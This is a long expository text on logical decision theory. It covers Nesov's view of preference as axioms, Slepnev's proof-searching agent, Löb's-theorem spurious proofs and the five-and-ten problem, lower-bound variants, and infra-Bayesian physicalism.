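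The agent's possible worlds are the outcomes that appear after "then" in the moral arguments it proves. They may be a small subset of the possible outcomes. For instance, the possible outcomes might be the integers while the possible worlds are all prime. In the example above, the fixed definition gives one possible world, with utility 10, and the dependent definition gives two, with utilities 10 and 5. The actual world is the one with utility 10, and the world with utility 5 is a false description of it that follows from the false premise A = 2.

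Many decision theories begin with a set of possible worlds and a utility for each. Here the agent derives both by proof from the separate definitions of its action and its utility. It can then discard the original preference, U = 5 × (3 − agent()), because the axioms for the action, together with "if A = 1, then U = 10" and "if A = 2, then U = 5", also fix the value of U. The new set of statements is equivalent to the original one, and it shows how the utility depends on the action.

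### Recovering a utility function

If there are thousands of possible actions, proving a moral argument for each one takes too long. The agent can look instead for a function that covers all of them. Nesov calls F a utility function if it meets two conditions:

1. The agent proves F(A) = U.
2. For each possible action X, the agent proves F(X) = Z for some possible utility Z.

The dependent definition gives F(x) = 5 × (3 − x), since F(1) = 10 and F(2) = 5. The second condition excludes a trivial solution, the constant function G that returns U for every argument. The agent can prove G(A) = U immediately, but it can't prove that G(2) is any particular number, because it does not know U.

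Suppose the agent can return any whole number from 0 to 1,000, agent2() is another program that the agent can prove equal to itself, and U = agent() × (100 − agent2()). The agent derives F(x) = x × (100 − x) and finds by algebra that the maximum is 2,500, at x = 50. If it had treated agent2() as a constant below 100, the same mistake as in world2(), both programs would have returned 1,000, for a utility of −900,000.

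Nesov argues that F is unique on the possible actions. Suppose that F and G both meet the conditions but that F(2) = 5 and G(2) = 7. The agent proves F(A) = U and G(A) = U. If A = 2, then U is both 5 and 7, so the agent can refute A = 2. As long as the agent can't refute any of its possible actions, no two utility functions that meet the conditions differ on them.

The argument holds only for what the agent can prove, not for everything the theory can prove. If the agent returns 1, the theory proves A = 1. Let H(1) = 10 and H(2) = 1,000. The theory then proves H(A) = U, so by the theory's standard H is as good a utility function as F, although it assigns an absurd value to action 2. The agent avoids H only because it doesn't know that A = 1. F's value at the untaken action therefore depends on the agent's ignorance as well as on the two definitions.

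One reader suggested starting from a function of this kind. The agent would model the world as world(X), where X ranges over possible agents, prove what the best possible agent would do, and then do that. The rule "choose the best" would then be part of the theory, and the reader hoped that the agent could also reason about its own decision without contradiction. But someone still has to decide where X appears in world(X), and Nesov considers finding that dependence to be most of the decision problem.

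### States, propositions and histories

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, the orthodox account of rational choice concentrates on how an agent should handle uncertainty and sets aside which desires it should have. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, points out that the usual justifications of expected utility start with the agent's preferences among acts rather than with utilities. Nesov's construction instead starts with a definition of utility and derives the choice of act from it.

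The best-known justification of this kind is Leonard Savage's, from the 1950s. Savage represents the agent's uncertainty as a set of states of the world and an act as a function from states to outcomes. If the agent's preferences among such functions satisfy certain axioms, there are a probability P and a utility u such that the agent ranks each act f by

Σ P(s) × u(f(s)),

where the sum runs over the states s.

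The states must not depend on the act, so somebody has to choose suitable states before applying the theory. Suppose U = 5 × (3 − agent2()), and the agent is 80 per cent sure that agent2() returns the same output as it does. If the states are "agent2() returns 1" and "agent2() returns 2", utility is 10 in the first and 5 in the second, whatever the agent does. Its two acts are then the same function from states to outcomes, so it has no reason to prefer either. If the states are instead "the outputs match" and "the outputs differ", returning 1 is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9, and returning 2 is worth 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 = 6. Savage's formula does not determine which pair of states to use.

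Richard Jeffrey's theory, from the 1960s, removes the division into acts, states and outcomes. All three are propositions, and an act is a proposition that the agent can make true. The desirability of a proposition X is

Des(X) = Σ P(Sᵢ | X) × Des(X and Sᵢ),

where the Sᵢ are any set of mutually exclusive propositions that together cover all the possibilities. Because the probabilities are conditional on the act, both sets of states in the example give 9 for returning 1 and 6 for returning 2.

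This is closer to Nesov's construction, where "A = 1" and "U = 10" are also sentences in one language. But Jeffrey's agent can use its 80 per cent confidence that the programs match, whereas Nesov's needs a proof. Jeffrey's theory can also value "nobody ever presses the button" as a single proposition, without assigning a utility to every complete history.

Dai's agent has preferences about how several programs run. In the general form of *Towards a New Decision Theory*, its utility function U takes a vector ⟨E1, E2, E3, ...⟩, where E1 is a complete execution history of program P1, E2 of program P2, and so on. If P_Y is the agent's probability distribution over these vectors given output Y, the agent picks the Y that maximises

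Σ P_Y(⟨E1, E2, ...⟩) × U(⟨E1, E2, ...⟩).

If what the agent wants in one program is independent of what happens in the others, this utility splits into a weight for each program and a separate utility function for each history. The weights then act as a probability distribution over which program is the real world. Some preferences don't split this way. For example, an agent may want a theorem discovered in at least one of two programs and not care about a second discovery. Its utility is 0 if neither program contains the discovery and 1 otherwise. A sum of separate utilities that gave 1 for a discovery in either program alone would give 2 for discoveries in both.

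In Nesov's terms, Dai's utility is one way to define U. Dai also suggested extending preferences from programs to all mathematical structures, perhaps as a utility function on sentences of set theory. An agent with such preferences would optimise the parts of mathematics that depend on its decisions and that it can reason about. In a later exchange, Nesov doubted that histories of the universe were the right basis for preferences, because nobody will ever know the true laws of physics with certainty. Dai answered that an agent that cares about every possible program has no laws to be uncertain about and is uncertain only about which programs it is in.

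*A way of specifying utility functions for UDT* (2011) raises a practical difficulty with that answer: it seems hard to find humans, or even paperclips, in the execution history of an arbitrary physics program. The post proposes using the universal prior, which gives each finite string of bits roughly the probability that a random program prints it. The agent would have preferences among strings and try to make the ones it prefers more probable. Like Chaitin's constant, the universal prior is a fixed mathematical object that the agent can partly control, because some of the random programs contain the agent.

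None of these representations provides the preferences. A comment under Dai's post compares the problem to engineering software, which can predict in detail how a building will behave but is useless if the plan is random. People act on their preferences without being able to state them in full, so a programmer cannot just write them into the agent.

### Preferences about which computations run

A more recent framework, which Kosoy and Appel describe in the 2021 post *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, addresses the problem of unknown physics. Its agent has hypotheses that cover computations and physical states together. These hypotheses can involve different kinds of physical state, so one might describe particles and another fields. A mathematical operation called the bridge transform takes a hypothesis and determines, roughly, which computations the physical universe executes. The agent's utility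 depends on those computations, so the agent can keep the same preference when it changes its mind about physics. It can also locate itself in the universe by finding where its own program runs.

Roughly speaking, a physical system runs a program if the system's state would have been different had the program's result been different. A working calculator meets this condition, but a painting of one doesn't. To apply this definition, the agent has to treat the results of programs as open. If it is certain that 2 + 2 = 4, every universe is compatible with that result, and the question "is the universe computing 2 + 2?" has a trivial answer.

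An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is, in the simplest case, a set of probability distributions, whereas an ordinary Bayesian hypothesis is a single distribution. The agent assigns no probabilities to the members of the set and judges a policy by its worst expected result over them. This lets it leave open what a program will output and how it will itself behave in the future. *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (Filan, 2022) discusses how the framework helps with naturalized induction, the problem of how an agent should form beliefs about a universe that contains it. Such an agent is smaller than its universe and can't hold a complete description of it. Nesov's agent, by contrast, starts with a complete definition of its utility and lacks only the time to work out what follows from it.

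Under the framework's monotonicity principle, running more computations can never make things worse, so an agent can value the running of a program but can't object to it. The principle rules out most people's preference that a simulation of somebody in agony not run. About a year after *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* was posted, one of its authors wrote in a review of it that this was the strongest objection to the framework, and that every known solution "requires biting a strange philosophical bullet". The review also reported little progress on the open problems but no new faults. A later update to Kosoy's research programme, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, reports work in several parallel directions and more open problems than researchers to take them on.

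Nesov's notion of preference has no such restriction. One can define U to be lower if a given program runs, provided one can write "this program runs" as a formula. Nesov leaves that formula to whoever writes the axioms, and Kosoy and Appel's bridge transform is an attempt to supply it.

### Equivalent definitions

If the preference is a set of axioms, its wording can affect what the agent does. A commenter raised this objection when Slepnev's proof-searching agent first led to the idea of preference as a fixed program. Many programs compute the same function, but an agent with finite resources may be able to prove things about one that it can't prove about another, so the commenter thought a function would capture preference better than a program.

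The axioms U = 5 × (3 − agent()) and U = 5 × (3 − agent2()) are meant to express the same preference, but an agent may act differently depending on which one it is given. Suppose the shortest proof that the two programs agree has 10,000 steps, and the agent stops after 1,000. Given the first axiom, it finds both moral arguments and returns 1. Given the second, it finds neither and falls back on a default action, which might be 2.

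Nesov replied that a program without inputs defines a constant, not a function, so only how it defines that constant can matter. He also said that a logical theory could replace the program. The commenter thought this removed much of the arbitrariness, since a theory in the logician's sense contains everything that follows from its axioms, however one words them. But a bounded agent never has all of those sentences. It starts from particular axioms, and their wording determines which proofs are short.

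The construction works only if two definitions can count as different preferences even when the theory proves them equal. If agent() returns 1, PA proves that 3 − agent() is 2, so it also proves that the fixed and the dependent definitions are equal. More generally, whenever two halting programs have equal outputs, PA proves that they do. If provably equal definitions counted as the same preference, a preference defined by a program would therefore reduce to the number the program outputs.

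A narrower standard would count two definitions as the same preference if the agent can prove them equal within its limits. But this relation may not be transitive. An agent limited to 1,000 proof steps might be able to prove the first definition equal to the second in 900 steps, and the second equal to a third in another 900, yet be unable to prove the first equal to the third. Treating the axioms themselves as the preference, as Nesov does, avoids both problems, but it makes differences in wording part of what the agent wants.

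The first open problem in Nesov's post is to give an exact account of what the agent can prove before it acts. The argument that F is unique also depends on this, because it joins several short proofs into a longer one, and the agent might have time for each part but not for the whole. Nesov also left open how an agent should decide when it can't find a utility function, how instrumental values fit in, and what happens in games between several agents. One reader doubted that anything without a utility function could act as an agent.

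The same reader also described a difficulty with approximation. Real agents simplify, and if two strategies give the same result in 99 per cent of situations, it seems sensible to compare them only on the rest. But whenever the reader tried to formalise this shortcut, the resulting agent lost at Newcomb's problem.

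## Choosing an action by searching for proofs

An agent that has its own source code and a definition of its utility still needs a procedure for choosing an action. Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, describes one that searches for moral arguments. His earlier program for the Prisoner's Dilemma, in *AI cooperation in practice*, searched for a proof that it and its opponent return the same value, and cooperated if it found one. That program did not compare utilities, so it did not help with other problems. The later agent is meant to do well in many different worlds, even if its programmer does not know in advance which one it will face.

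### The algorithm

The agent can read the source code of both agent() and world(). It does the following:

1. Generate every possible proof up to a fixed maximum length, and check each one.
2. Whenever a valid proof ends in a sentence of the form "agent() == A implies world() == U", where A and U are particular numbers, record the pair.
3. When the search is over, return the A that goes with the largest U.

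If the search records nothing, the agent needs a default, and Slepnev suggested returning zero or a random action. The search always ends because there are finitely many strings up to a given length. Two such agents in a Prisoner's Dilemma would call each other forever if each ran world(). One reader feared this would happen, but the agents only prove things about the code of world() and don't run it.

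In the first version of Newcomb's problem, world(), the agent finds short proofs of two theorems:

- If agent() == 1, then world() == 1,000,000.
- If agent() == 2, then world() == 1,000.

Each proof substitutes the supposed value of agent() into the code of world() and computes the result, without using the source code of agent(). The larger U is 1,000,000, so the agent returns 1, and world() does return 1,000,000.

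In world2(), where the predictor is a separate program agent2(), the agent must first prove that agent2() == agent(), and this step does use the agent's source code. For example, if agent2() is the same search with its variables renamed, the agent can match the two programs line by line without working out what either returns. Once it has proved the equality, the two proofs work as before. The agent's own code doesn't have to appear in the world. A comment under Slepnev's post describes a world that calls agent1() for the prediction and agent2() for the move, while the agent knows itself as agent3(). If the agent can prove that all three are equal, it makes the same choice.

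Slepnev conceded that when the calls to agent() are easy to find, his algorithm adds little to the simpler method of replacing the calls with each action in turn and comparing the results. He wanted to show that an agent with complete knowledge of its own code can still consider actions it won't take.

### Why false premises do no harm

When the agent returns 1, "agent() == 2" is false, so by explosion PA also proves that if agent() == 2, then world() returns a billion. The algorithm would fail if the agent found that proof.

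Suppose it found two different values for returning 2, say 1,000 and 2,000.

1. Together, the two theorems imply that if agent() == 2, then 1,000 = 2,000. PA refutes this equation, so the agent can prove that agent() is not 2.
2. By explosion, it can then prove that agent() == 2 implies world() == 1,000,000,000, or any other number that fits within the length limit.
3. The promised utility is now larger than anything it has proved about returning 1, so it returns 2.
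4. PA proves the output of any program that halts, so it proves agent() == 2. By step 1 it also proves the opposite, so PA is inconsistent.

If PA is consistent, the agent therefore doesn't find two values for the same action, provided the limit leaves room for the extra steps. Each action seems to have one definite result, as Nesov discusses in *Controlling Constant Programs* under the heading "Consequences appear consistent". For the action the agent takes, the recorded value is also the true one. PA proves what agent() returns, and hence that world() returns the recorded U, and a consistent PA cannot also prove that world() returns something else.

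If the agent proved agent() == 1 well within the length limit, it would go on to prove that agent() is not 2, which vacuously implies that returning 2 yields a billion. It would then return 2, contradicting its own proof. Any proof of its own decision must therefore be so close to the length limit that the agent cannot extend it in this way. The obvious proof, which retraces the whole search, is far too long to fit within the limit.

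One reader asked why the agent can't use this reasoning on itself. It would conclude that it will find only the two intended theorems and so return 1, which means agent() is not 2, and explosion would be possible after all. But this argument requires the consistency of PA, which PA doesn't prove. The agent can prove both theorems, but it can't rule out finding another that implies a higher utility. For an agent with a length limit, the obstacle is partly the length of the proofs. As a comment under *A model of UDT without proof limits* (2012) notes, a theory can prove, for each fixed n, that no proof of length n or less ends in a contradiction. The four steps above imply that no such result leads to a usable proof of "agent() is not 2" well under the length limit.

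Another commenter proposed adding the agent's goal to its theory as an axiom: if returning a yields u, returning b yields v, and u is greater than v, then agent() is not b. Applied to the two theorems about Newcomb's problem, this axiom correctly implies that agent() is not 2. But the theory can then also prove "if agent() == 2, then world() == 1,000,000,000", because the premise has been refuted. Together with the theorem about returning 1, this new theorem and the axiom imply that agent() is not 1 either. Since the agent must return 1 or 2, the theory is inconsistent. The rule for choosing an action based on theorems therefore has to stay outside the theory that proves them. The code of agent() avoids this problem because it uses only the theorems that the search finds, whereas the axiom applies to every true implication.

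Slepnev uses the algorithm to explain what "could" means in a deterministic world. The agent could take both boxes in the sense that it works out what would follow if it did and has no usable proof that it won't take them. He claims this only for an agent's reasoning about itself.

Soares and Fallenstein show why the account doesn't extend to other agents. Their version of the procedure goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and returns the first action that PA proves leads to the outcome being considered. In the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, it finds no proof that either move yields 3, then finds a proof that cooperation yields 2, and cooperates. They then apply it to a program that always returns Low, in a world where High, Med and Low yield 3, 2 and 1. PA proves that the program doesn't return Med, so it also proves that if the program returns Med, the outcome is 3. If the procedure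 considers Med before High, it names Med as the best action. No contradiction follows, because the program returns Low whatever PA proves. The consistency argument works only if the agent that finds the proofs also acts on them.

### Proving lower bounds

Slepnev's agent needs an exact utility for each action. *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT* (2012; cousin_it is Slepnev's forum name) proposes a variant that needs only lower bounds. For a fixed time, the agent enumerates proofs of the form "agent() == A implies world() ≥ u", where u is a fraction written in a standard form, and then returns the A with the highest u.

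The variant was designed for utilities that are real numbers. Suppose the agent has proved that one action yields √2 + √3 and another yields π. It can't rank these expressions just by reading them, and no general method decides whether two definitions define the same real number. With bounds, the agent can choose the first action once it proves that this action yields at least 3.146, because the second yields less than 3.142. There is a fraction between any two different real numbers, so a long enough search finds a bound that separates the best action from the rest, if the theory can prove one.

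In Newcomb's problem, the agent returns 1 if its theory is sound and its search is long enough to prove that returning 1 yields at least 1,000,000. The agent acts on the highest bound it has found, which is then at least 1,000,000, whichever action that bound concerns. Taking that action makes the premise of the proved statement true, so world() returns at least 1,000,000, which happens only if the agent returns 1. Also proving that returning 1 yields at least 0 does no harm, because the agent uses the higher bound.

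Lower bounds also help when the exact utility is unprovable. In the discussion of *Another attempt to explain UDT* (cousin_it, 2010), Slepnev posed a problem in which action A pays 5 dollars and action B pays 10. Whichever action it takes, the agent gets one more dollar if anyone ever proves a contradiction in PA. To prove that B pays exactly 10, PA would in effect have to prove its own consistency. But PA easily proves that A pays at least 5 and B at least 10, so the lower-bound agent chooses B.

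The lower-bound agent ignores how likely an action is to yield more than its guaranteed minimum. A commenter changed the bonuses so that A pays 5 dollars, plus another 6 if anyone ever proves that P and NP differ, and B pays 10 dollars, plus another 5 if anyone ever proves they are equal. Someone who thinks P and NP very probably differ, and that a proof will be found, would expect about 11 dollars from A and 10 from B. The agent still takes B, unless it can prove more about the bonuses.

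An agent can choose badly if it also proves upper bounds and acts as soon as the ranges for different actions no longer overlap. This design preceded the variant and would need no time limit, but it fails. Suppose the agent soon proves that agent() is not 1. By explosion, it can then prove that returning 1 has a utility of exactly 0, while it correctly proves that returning 2 has a utility of exactly 1,000. The ranges don't overlap, so the agent takes both boxes, which makes its first proof correct. An upper bound can make a good action look bad, and the agent never tests that bound because it avoids the action.

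### The length limit and the cost of the search

The maximum proof length is part of the agent's code, and nothing in the world program determines it. In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), Slepnev calls it a "magic constant". If the limit allows a proof about returning 2 but not a longer one about returning 1, the agent returns 2, even if returning 1 would have been much better. In *AI cooperation in practice*, he had set the limit at 3^^^^3, a number far too large to write out in digits. A limit that large is enough for the proofs in any simple problem, but it's still arbitrary.

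Without a limit, the agent needs another rule for when to stop searching. If it stops once it has a theorem about each action, a spurious proof could end the search before it reaches the intended one. With a large enough limit, the search also finds the intended theorem about the best action, and the agent compares it with the spurious one. A later design needs no limit because it asks a halting oracle which theorems have proofs.

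The search is also too slow to be practical. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10^170 strings of 100 symbols, and even the proofs for Newcomb's problem would be longer than 100 symbols in a fully formal language. Slepnev called the method "completely impractical" and suggested that a more realistic agent might accept proofs from outside, for instance by reading books on game theory. Such an agent would have to trust whoever chose the proofs, since *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012) shows that a supplier can mislead the agent with a valid proof.

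An impractical algorithm can still define the ideal that practical ones approximate. For example, the shortest route through a set of cities doesn't depend on the method used to find it. One reader doubted that proof search offers such a standard, because what "would happen" if the agent did X seems to depend on the algorithm that makes the choice. Slepnev answered that most of the relevant proofs use only the places where world() calls the agent, so one can try different agents in the same world and compare the results. This works if the world depends only on agent()'s return value. If world() inspects the agent's code or counts its steps, it can be written to penalise any particular algorithm, so no agent does well in every such world.

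Another commenter tried to make the search useful when the agent can't find the required proofs. The agent would prove statements of the form "if X and agent() == A, then world() == U", where X is an unproved assumption, and give more weight to results with shorter assumptions. But X can be a falsehood such as 0 = 1, which is very short and implies any utility. The commenter accepted this objection and had no fix for it.

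### True conditionals and provable conditionals

In the discussion of Slepnev's post, Benja Fallenstein considered replacing the proof search with a function that assigns probabilities to logical statements. For each action, the agent would multiply each possible utility by the probability of the matching conditional and add up the results, then take the action with the highest total. Fallenstein's example shows that such a function can mislead the agent even when it gives little probability to false statements, which seems a natural way to judge it.

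Suppose world() returns 1,000 if agent() == 1 and 5 otherwise. The function gives a probability of 99 per cent to each of two conditionals:

- If agent() == 1, then world() == 1.
- If agent() == 2, then world() == 5.

If the remaining 1 per cent is assigned to a utility of 0 in each case, returning 1 has an expected utility of 0.99 and returning 2 has an expected utility of 4.95. The agent returns 2 and gets 5 instead of 1,000. Both conditionals are true, the first because its premise is false and the second because world() does return 5, so the function gave a high probability only to true statements. The first conditional would have been false if the agent had returned 1, but the agent returned 2 because of the probabilities the function assigned.

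Slepnev's agent avoids this mistake. It proves from the code of world() that returning 1 yields 1,000, and this proof doesn't depend on which action the agent takes. "If agent() == 1, then world() == 1,000" is also true in Fallenstein's example, but there the function gives it almost no probability. Truth therefore doesn't distinguish the useful conditional from the misleading one. Provability in PA without a length limit doesn't either, because once the agent has returned 2, PA can prove that it did, and can therefore prove both conditionals about returning 1. Slepnev's agent avoids the mistake because its search finds the useful proof before the agent acts.

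## How valid proofs can lead to a bad choice

Slepnev's agent collects every moral argument up to its length limit before choosing, so it compares any misleading argument with the intended ones. Small changes to the search remove this protection. Fallenstein was the first to point out that an agent might then act on a spurious proof. Such a proof is valid, but its conclusion holds only because the agent does not take the action in question, or because acting on the proof makes the conclusion true.

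### The five-and-ten problem

The usual illustration is a choice between a 5-dollar bill and a 10-dollar bill. The agent program A() returns 5 or 10, the world program U() returns the same number, and the agent knows the code of both. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant (2018), in the LessWrong post *Decision Theory*, give the agent this procedure:

1. Spend a long time searching for proofs of sentences of the form "if A() = 5, then U() = x, and if A() = 10, then U() = y", where x and y are 0, 5 or 10.
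2. If the search finds such a proof with x greater than y, return 5.
3. Otherwise, return 10.

If the search is long enough, the agent returns 5, although one would expect the search to fail and the agent to return 10. Let S be the sentence "if A() = 5, then U() = 5, and if A() = 10, then U() = 0".

1. Suppose PA proves S. The search finds a proof of S, and because 5 is greater than 0, the agent returns 5.
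2. The world program then also returns 5, so the first half of S is true.
3. A() is not 10, so the second half of S has a false premise and is true as well.
4. Steps 1 to 3 use only the code of the two programs, so PA can carry them out. PA therefore proves "if S is provable, then S".
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves S.
6. The agent finds the proof and returns 5.

The usual form of Löb's theorem covers proofs of any length, but a bounded version gives the same result for searches that limit proof length, when the limit is large enough.

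PA proves nothing false here. It also proves the intended theorem that if A() = 10, then U() = 10. Together with S, this implies that A() is not 10, which is true. For Slepnev's agent, two different values for one action led to a contradiction, but Demski and Garrabrant's agent has no such safeguard because it ignores every proof that favours 10.

*Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* reduces the mistake to a simpler case. An agent can drink coffee, with utility 1, or kill itself, with utility −100. Its rule is to kill itself if it can prove that it will, and otherwise to drink coffee. By Löb's theorem, it kills itself. The rule has the same form as the program that returns 1 if PA proves that it returns 1. Nobody would write this rule deliberately, but the five-and-ten agent contains it implicitly, because a proof that it takes 5 yields a proof that taking 10 has utility 0.

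### When the order of the search matters

Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, derives the same bad choice for an agent that treats both actions alike. For each action, the agent goes through the possible utilities in a fixed order and uses a halting oracle to check whether PA proves that taking the action implies that utility. It records the first utility for which there is a proof, then takes the action with the higher recorded utility. Some steps of the derivation require the order of the search to be provable in PA.

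1. From the code of the world, PA proves that if A() = 5, then U() = 5.
2. PA also proves that this sentence is provable.
3. (*) PA proves that the agent finds this sentence and records 5 for taking 5.
4. Now suppose that PA proves A() = 5. It then proves that A() is not 10.
5. By explosion, it proves that if A() = 10, then U() = 0.
6. (*) The agent finds this sentence and records 0 for taking 10.
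7. Because 5 is greater than 0, the agent returns 5. PA has now proved that if "A() = 5" is provable, then A() = 5.
8. By Löb's theorem, PA proves A() = 5, and the agent takes 5.

The marked steps infer from the existence of a proof that the agent records its result, which does not follow in general. At step 6, for instance, PA also proves that taking 10 yields utility 10, and an agent that asked about 10 first would record that instead. The derivation works if the agent asks about utility 5 first for taking 5 and about utility 0 first for taking 10. PA can derive this order from the agent's code.

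As Benson-Tilsen notes, the marked steps can't be available for both actions, because PA would then also prove A() = 10 and be inconsistent. With the order just given, the opposite derivation fails. Suppose PA proves A() = 10. The agent still records 5 for taking 5. For taking 10, it first checks whether PA proves a utility of 0. PA already proves A() = 10 and hence U() = 10, so it would prove a utility of 0 only if it were inconsistent. If PA is consistent, the agent therefore records 10 and returns 10. But PA does not prove its own consistency, so it cannot derive "A() = 10" from "A() = 10 is provable", and Löb's theorem does not apply.

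Eigil Rischel noticed the same asymmetry in Demski and Garrabrant's agent. The agent returns 5 only if it finds a proof that 5 is better, and returns 10 only if it finds no such proof. PA can't prove that no such proof exists unless we add its consistency as an assumption.

Another reader asked why the problem seems to favour 5. Demski answered that the asymmetry comes from the agent's code. If the code checked for proofs in favour of 10 first, the same reasoning would make the agent take 10. Even a design that accepts whichever proof it finds first has to search in some order. Programmers who build theorem provers usually think of proofs as a fixed stock, so they would not expect search order to affect which theorems are true.

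### A supplier of valid proofs

Slepnev's *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* has a separate program Q choose the proof. The agent A receives a proof P, checks it, and acts on it if it is valid:

```
U():
    return 5 if A(Q()) == 1, otherwise 10

A(P):
    if P validly proves that some action a yields exactly u,
    and that any other action yields at most u:
        return a
    otherwise, choose by some other method
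```

The proof P can refer to the agent's action as A(Q()), where Q is a program that generates P. It cannot mention A(P) directly, because P would then have to contain a sentence that contains P.

Let X be the sentence "if A(Q()) is 1, then U() is 5, and if A(Q()) is not 1, then U() is at most 5". Q enumerates all proofs until it finds a proof of X, then returns that proof.

1. If X is provable, Q finds a proof of it.
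2. The agent checks the proof, finds it valid, and returns 1.
3. U() then returns 5, which makes the first half of X true. The second half has a false premise, so X is true.
4. PA can carry out this reasoning, so it proves "if X is provable, then X".
5. By Löb's theorem, X is provable.

Q therefore finds its proof, and the agent takes action 1 and gets 5 dollars, when any other action would have paid 10. X is true once the agent has taken action 1, so this doesn't mean that the proof system can prove falsehoods, a possibility one reader raised.

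In the discussion of the post, Nesov said the danger arises when Q accepts only a spurious moral argument and the agent acts on what Q finds. An ordinary search would stop at any moral argument, including the natural proof that some other action yields 10. Q rejects that proof and continues searching, a bias Nesov called "motivated skepticism". The search still succeeds because the agent will act on its result, which makes the spurious argument provable. The five-and-ten agent of Demski and Garrabrant has the same bias in its own code, since it disregards every proof in favour of 10.

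A searcher can also mislead the agent by accident. Suppose U() runs a long computation before it returns 10. The natural proof that another action is better has to follow that computation, so it becomes longer. The spurious proof for action 1 can ignore that branch of the program and stays about the same length. If the programmer makes the searcher start with the actions likely to have short proofs, it may therefore find the spurious proof first. If the long computation ended in 0 instead of 10, the same spurious proof would lead the agent to the correct action, so a correct choice does not show that the agent's reasoning was sound.

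Readers then tried to construct a world that would mislead an agent that simply acts on the shortest moral argument. One proposed world program itself searches for the spurious proof and adjusts its payoffs if it succeeds. The objection was that Löb's theorem requires "if S is provable, then S", which is not evident when the agent might find and act on another proof first.

### The dispute over the assumptions

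*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* later raised the same objection against the five-and-ten argument. It disputes the step "if I can prove that taking 5 pays 5 and taking 10 pays 0, then I will take 5". On one reading, the agent stops at the first proof that ranks the actions. It would then have to prove that no contrary proof comes earlier, which it can't do in general. On the other reading, the agent searches only for a proof that taking 5 pays 5 and taking 10 pays 0. The step then holds, but the programmer has built an odd agent that either takes 5 or searches forever. Its failure is therefore not very interesting.

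The objection is correct for agents whose search order can't be used in a PA proof. Benson-Tilsen's asterisks mark the same gap, and a known search order closes it. Demski and Garrabrant's agent fits neither reading. It accepts any proof that 5 is better and returns 10 if the search runs out, so it would do well if no spurious proof existed. For this agent, the step needs no assumption about search order, because a proof in favour of 10 never stops the search.

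A commenter on the post argued that the five-and-ten problem does not depend on one algorithm. On this view, the problem is a test for decision procedures. The question is what an agent could be thinking in the hypothetical case where it takes 5, and what the agent that takes 10 should conclude about that thinking. The commenter conceded that a breakdown is not inevitable, and that one usually has to alter an algorithm before one can run the test. The original poster found this broader argument less convincing and wanted to discuss only the use of Löb's theorem.

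Fallenstein, in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, a note from a workshop in December 2013, asks which designs are vulnerable:

- A maximiser compares the utilities of all its actions, so it relies on conditionals about actions it will not take. A spurious proof can make one of those conditionals misleading.
- A satisficer takes any action that it can prove pays at least some fixed amount, such as 7 dollars. It relies only on a conditional about the action it takes. If it took 5 on the strength of a proof that 5 pays at least 7, the premise would be true and the conclusion false, which is impossible in a sound theory.
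- A "meliorizer" has a fallback action and departs from it only if it can prove that some other action pays more. It needs a conditional about the fallback, which it then doesn't take, so it is as vulnerable as the maximiser.

Fallenstein considers meliorizers because realistic agents can seldom prove that an action is the best of all. Meliorizers still have the problem, since Demski and Garrabrant's agent is one, with 10 as its fallback.

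Ian Televan questioned whether anything had gone wrong, since the code never instructs the agent to maximise utility and the agent does what its programmer wrote when it returns 5. Demski replied that the purpose of an agent design is to do well, and that 10 is better than 5. Someone who had not heard of spurious proofs might write such an agent by accident, and Demski said somebody had once seriously proposed something like it.

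Konstantin Surkov asked why people easily take the 10 dollars. Demski answered that a person who knows she will take the 10 may also make absurd predictions about taking the 5, for example that she would have to be blind. These predictions do no harm because she takes the 10 anyway. A formal agent can instead take the 5, know that it does, and make an absurd prediction about the 10 that stops it from seeing its mistake. "If I take 10, I get 0" is true of this agent only because it takes 5, so the conditional gives it no reason to take 5. Further thought doesn't correct the mistake, because the conditional is a theorem.

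### Recognising a spurious proof

These cases suggest some questions to ask about an agent design:

1. Does the agent rely on conditionals about actions that it does not take? If it relies only on a conditional about the action it takes, a sound theory ensures that the promised result is real.
2. Is the search biased? It may ignore proofs in favour of one action, stop at the first theorem about each action, or depend on someone who selects the proofs.
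3. Can the agent's theory prove that the agent would make a sentence true by finding a proof of it? This is the premise that Löb's theorem needs.
4. Does the proof about the rejected action depend on what that action pays? If we change the payoff for taking 10 to 1,000, the natural proof yields 1,000, but the spurious proof still yields 0.
5. Does the design guard only against proofs about the agent's own action? A proof about a copy may have the same effect.

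Garrabrant gave an example of the fifth case. Two copies of an agent each face the five-and-ten problem, and both get nothing if they choose differently. The agent disregards proofs about its own action and takes 5 if its results conflict. It proves that the copies always choose the same amount, which makes taking 10 worth 10. If it also proves that the other copy takes 5, taking 10 is worth nothing. These results conflict, so both copies take 5, and the proof that they do again comes from Löb's theorem. The reader whose proposal Garrabrant was criticising answered that neither copy could prove this, because the proposal gives each a tiny chance of acting otherwise.

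No general test separates spurious conditionals from sound ones. Both kinds can be true theorems, as Fallenstein's example of the misleading probabilities showed. Garrabrant conjectured that proof length might be enough to tell them apart. If the shortest proof of "if P, then Q" is much shorter than any proof of "if P, then not-Q", then Q should be a legitimate consequence of supposing P. This test gives the right result in the simple five-and-ten problem, where the shortest proofs follow directly from the code of U().

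*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a world in which the conjecture fails. Action 2 pays 5. Action 1 pays 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't. The agent takes action 1 if PA proves that action 1 pays 10, and otherwise takes action 2. PA is consistent, so intuitively action 1 would pay 10. But PA proves that it pays 0:

1. Suppose the agent takes action 1. By its code, PA must have proved that action 1 pays 10.
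2. PA can verify that it has such a proof, so it also proves that the agent takes action 1.
3. PA therefore proves that the agent gets 10, and hence that PA is consistent.
4. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA is then inconsistent, so action 1 pays 0.

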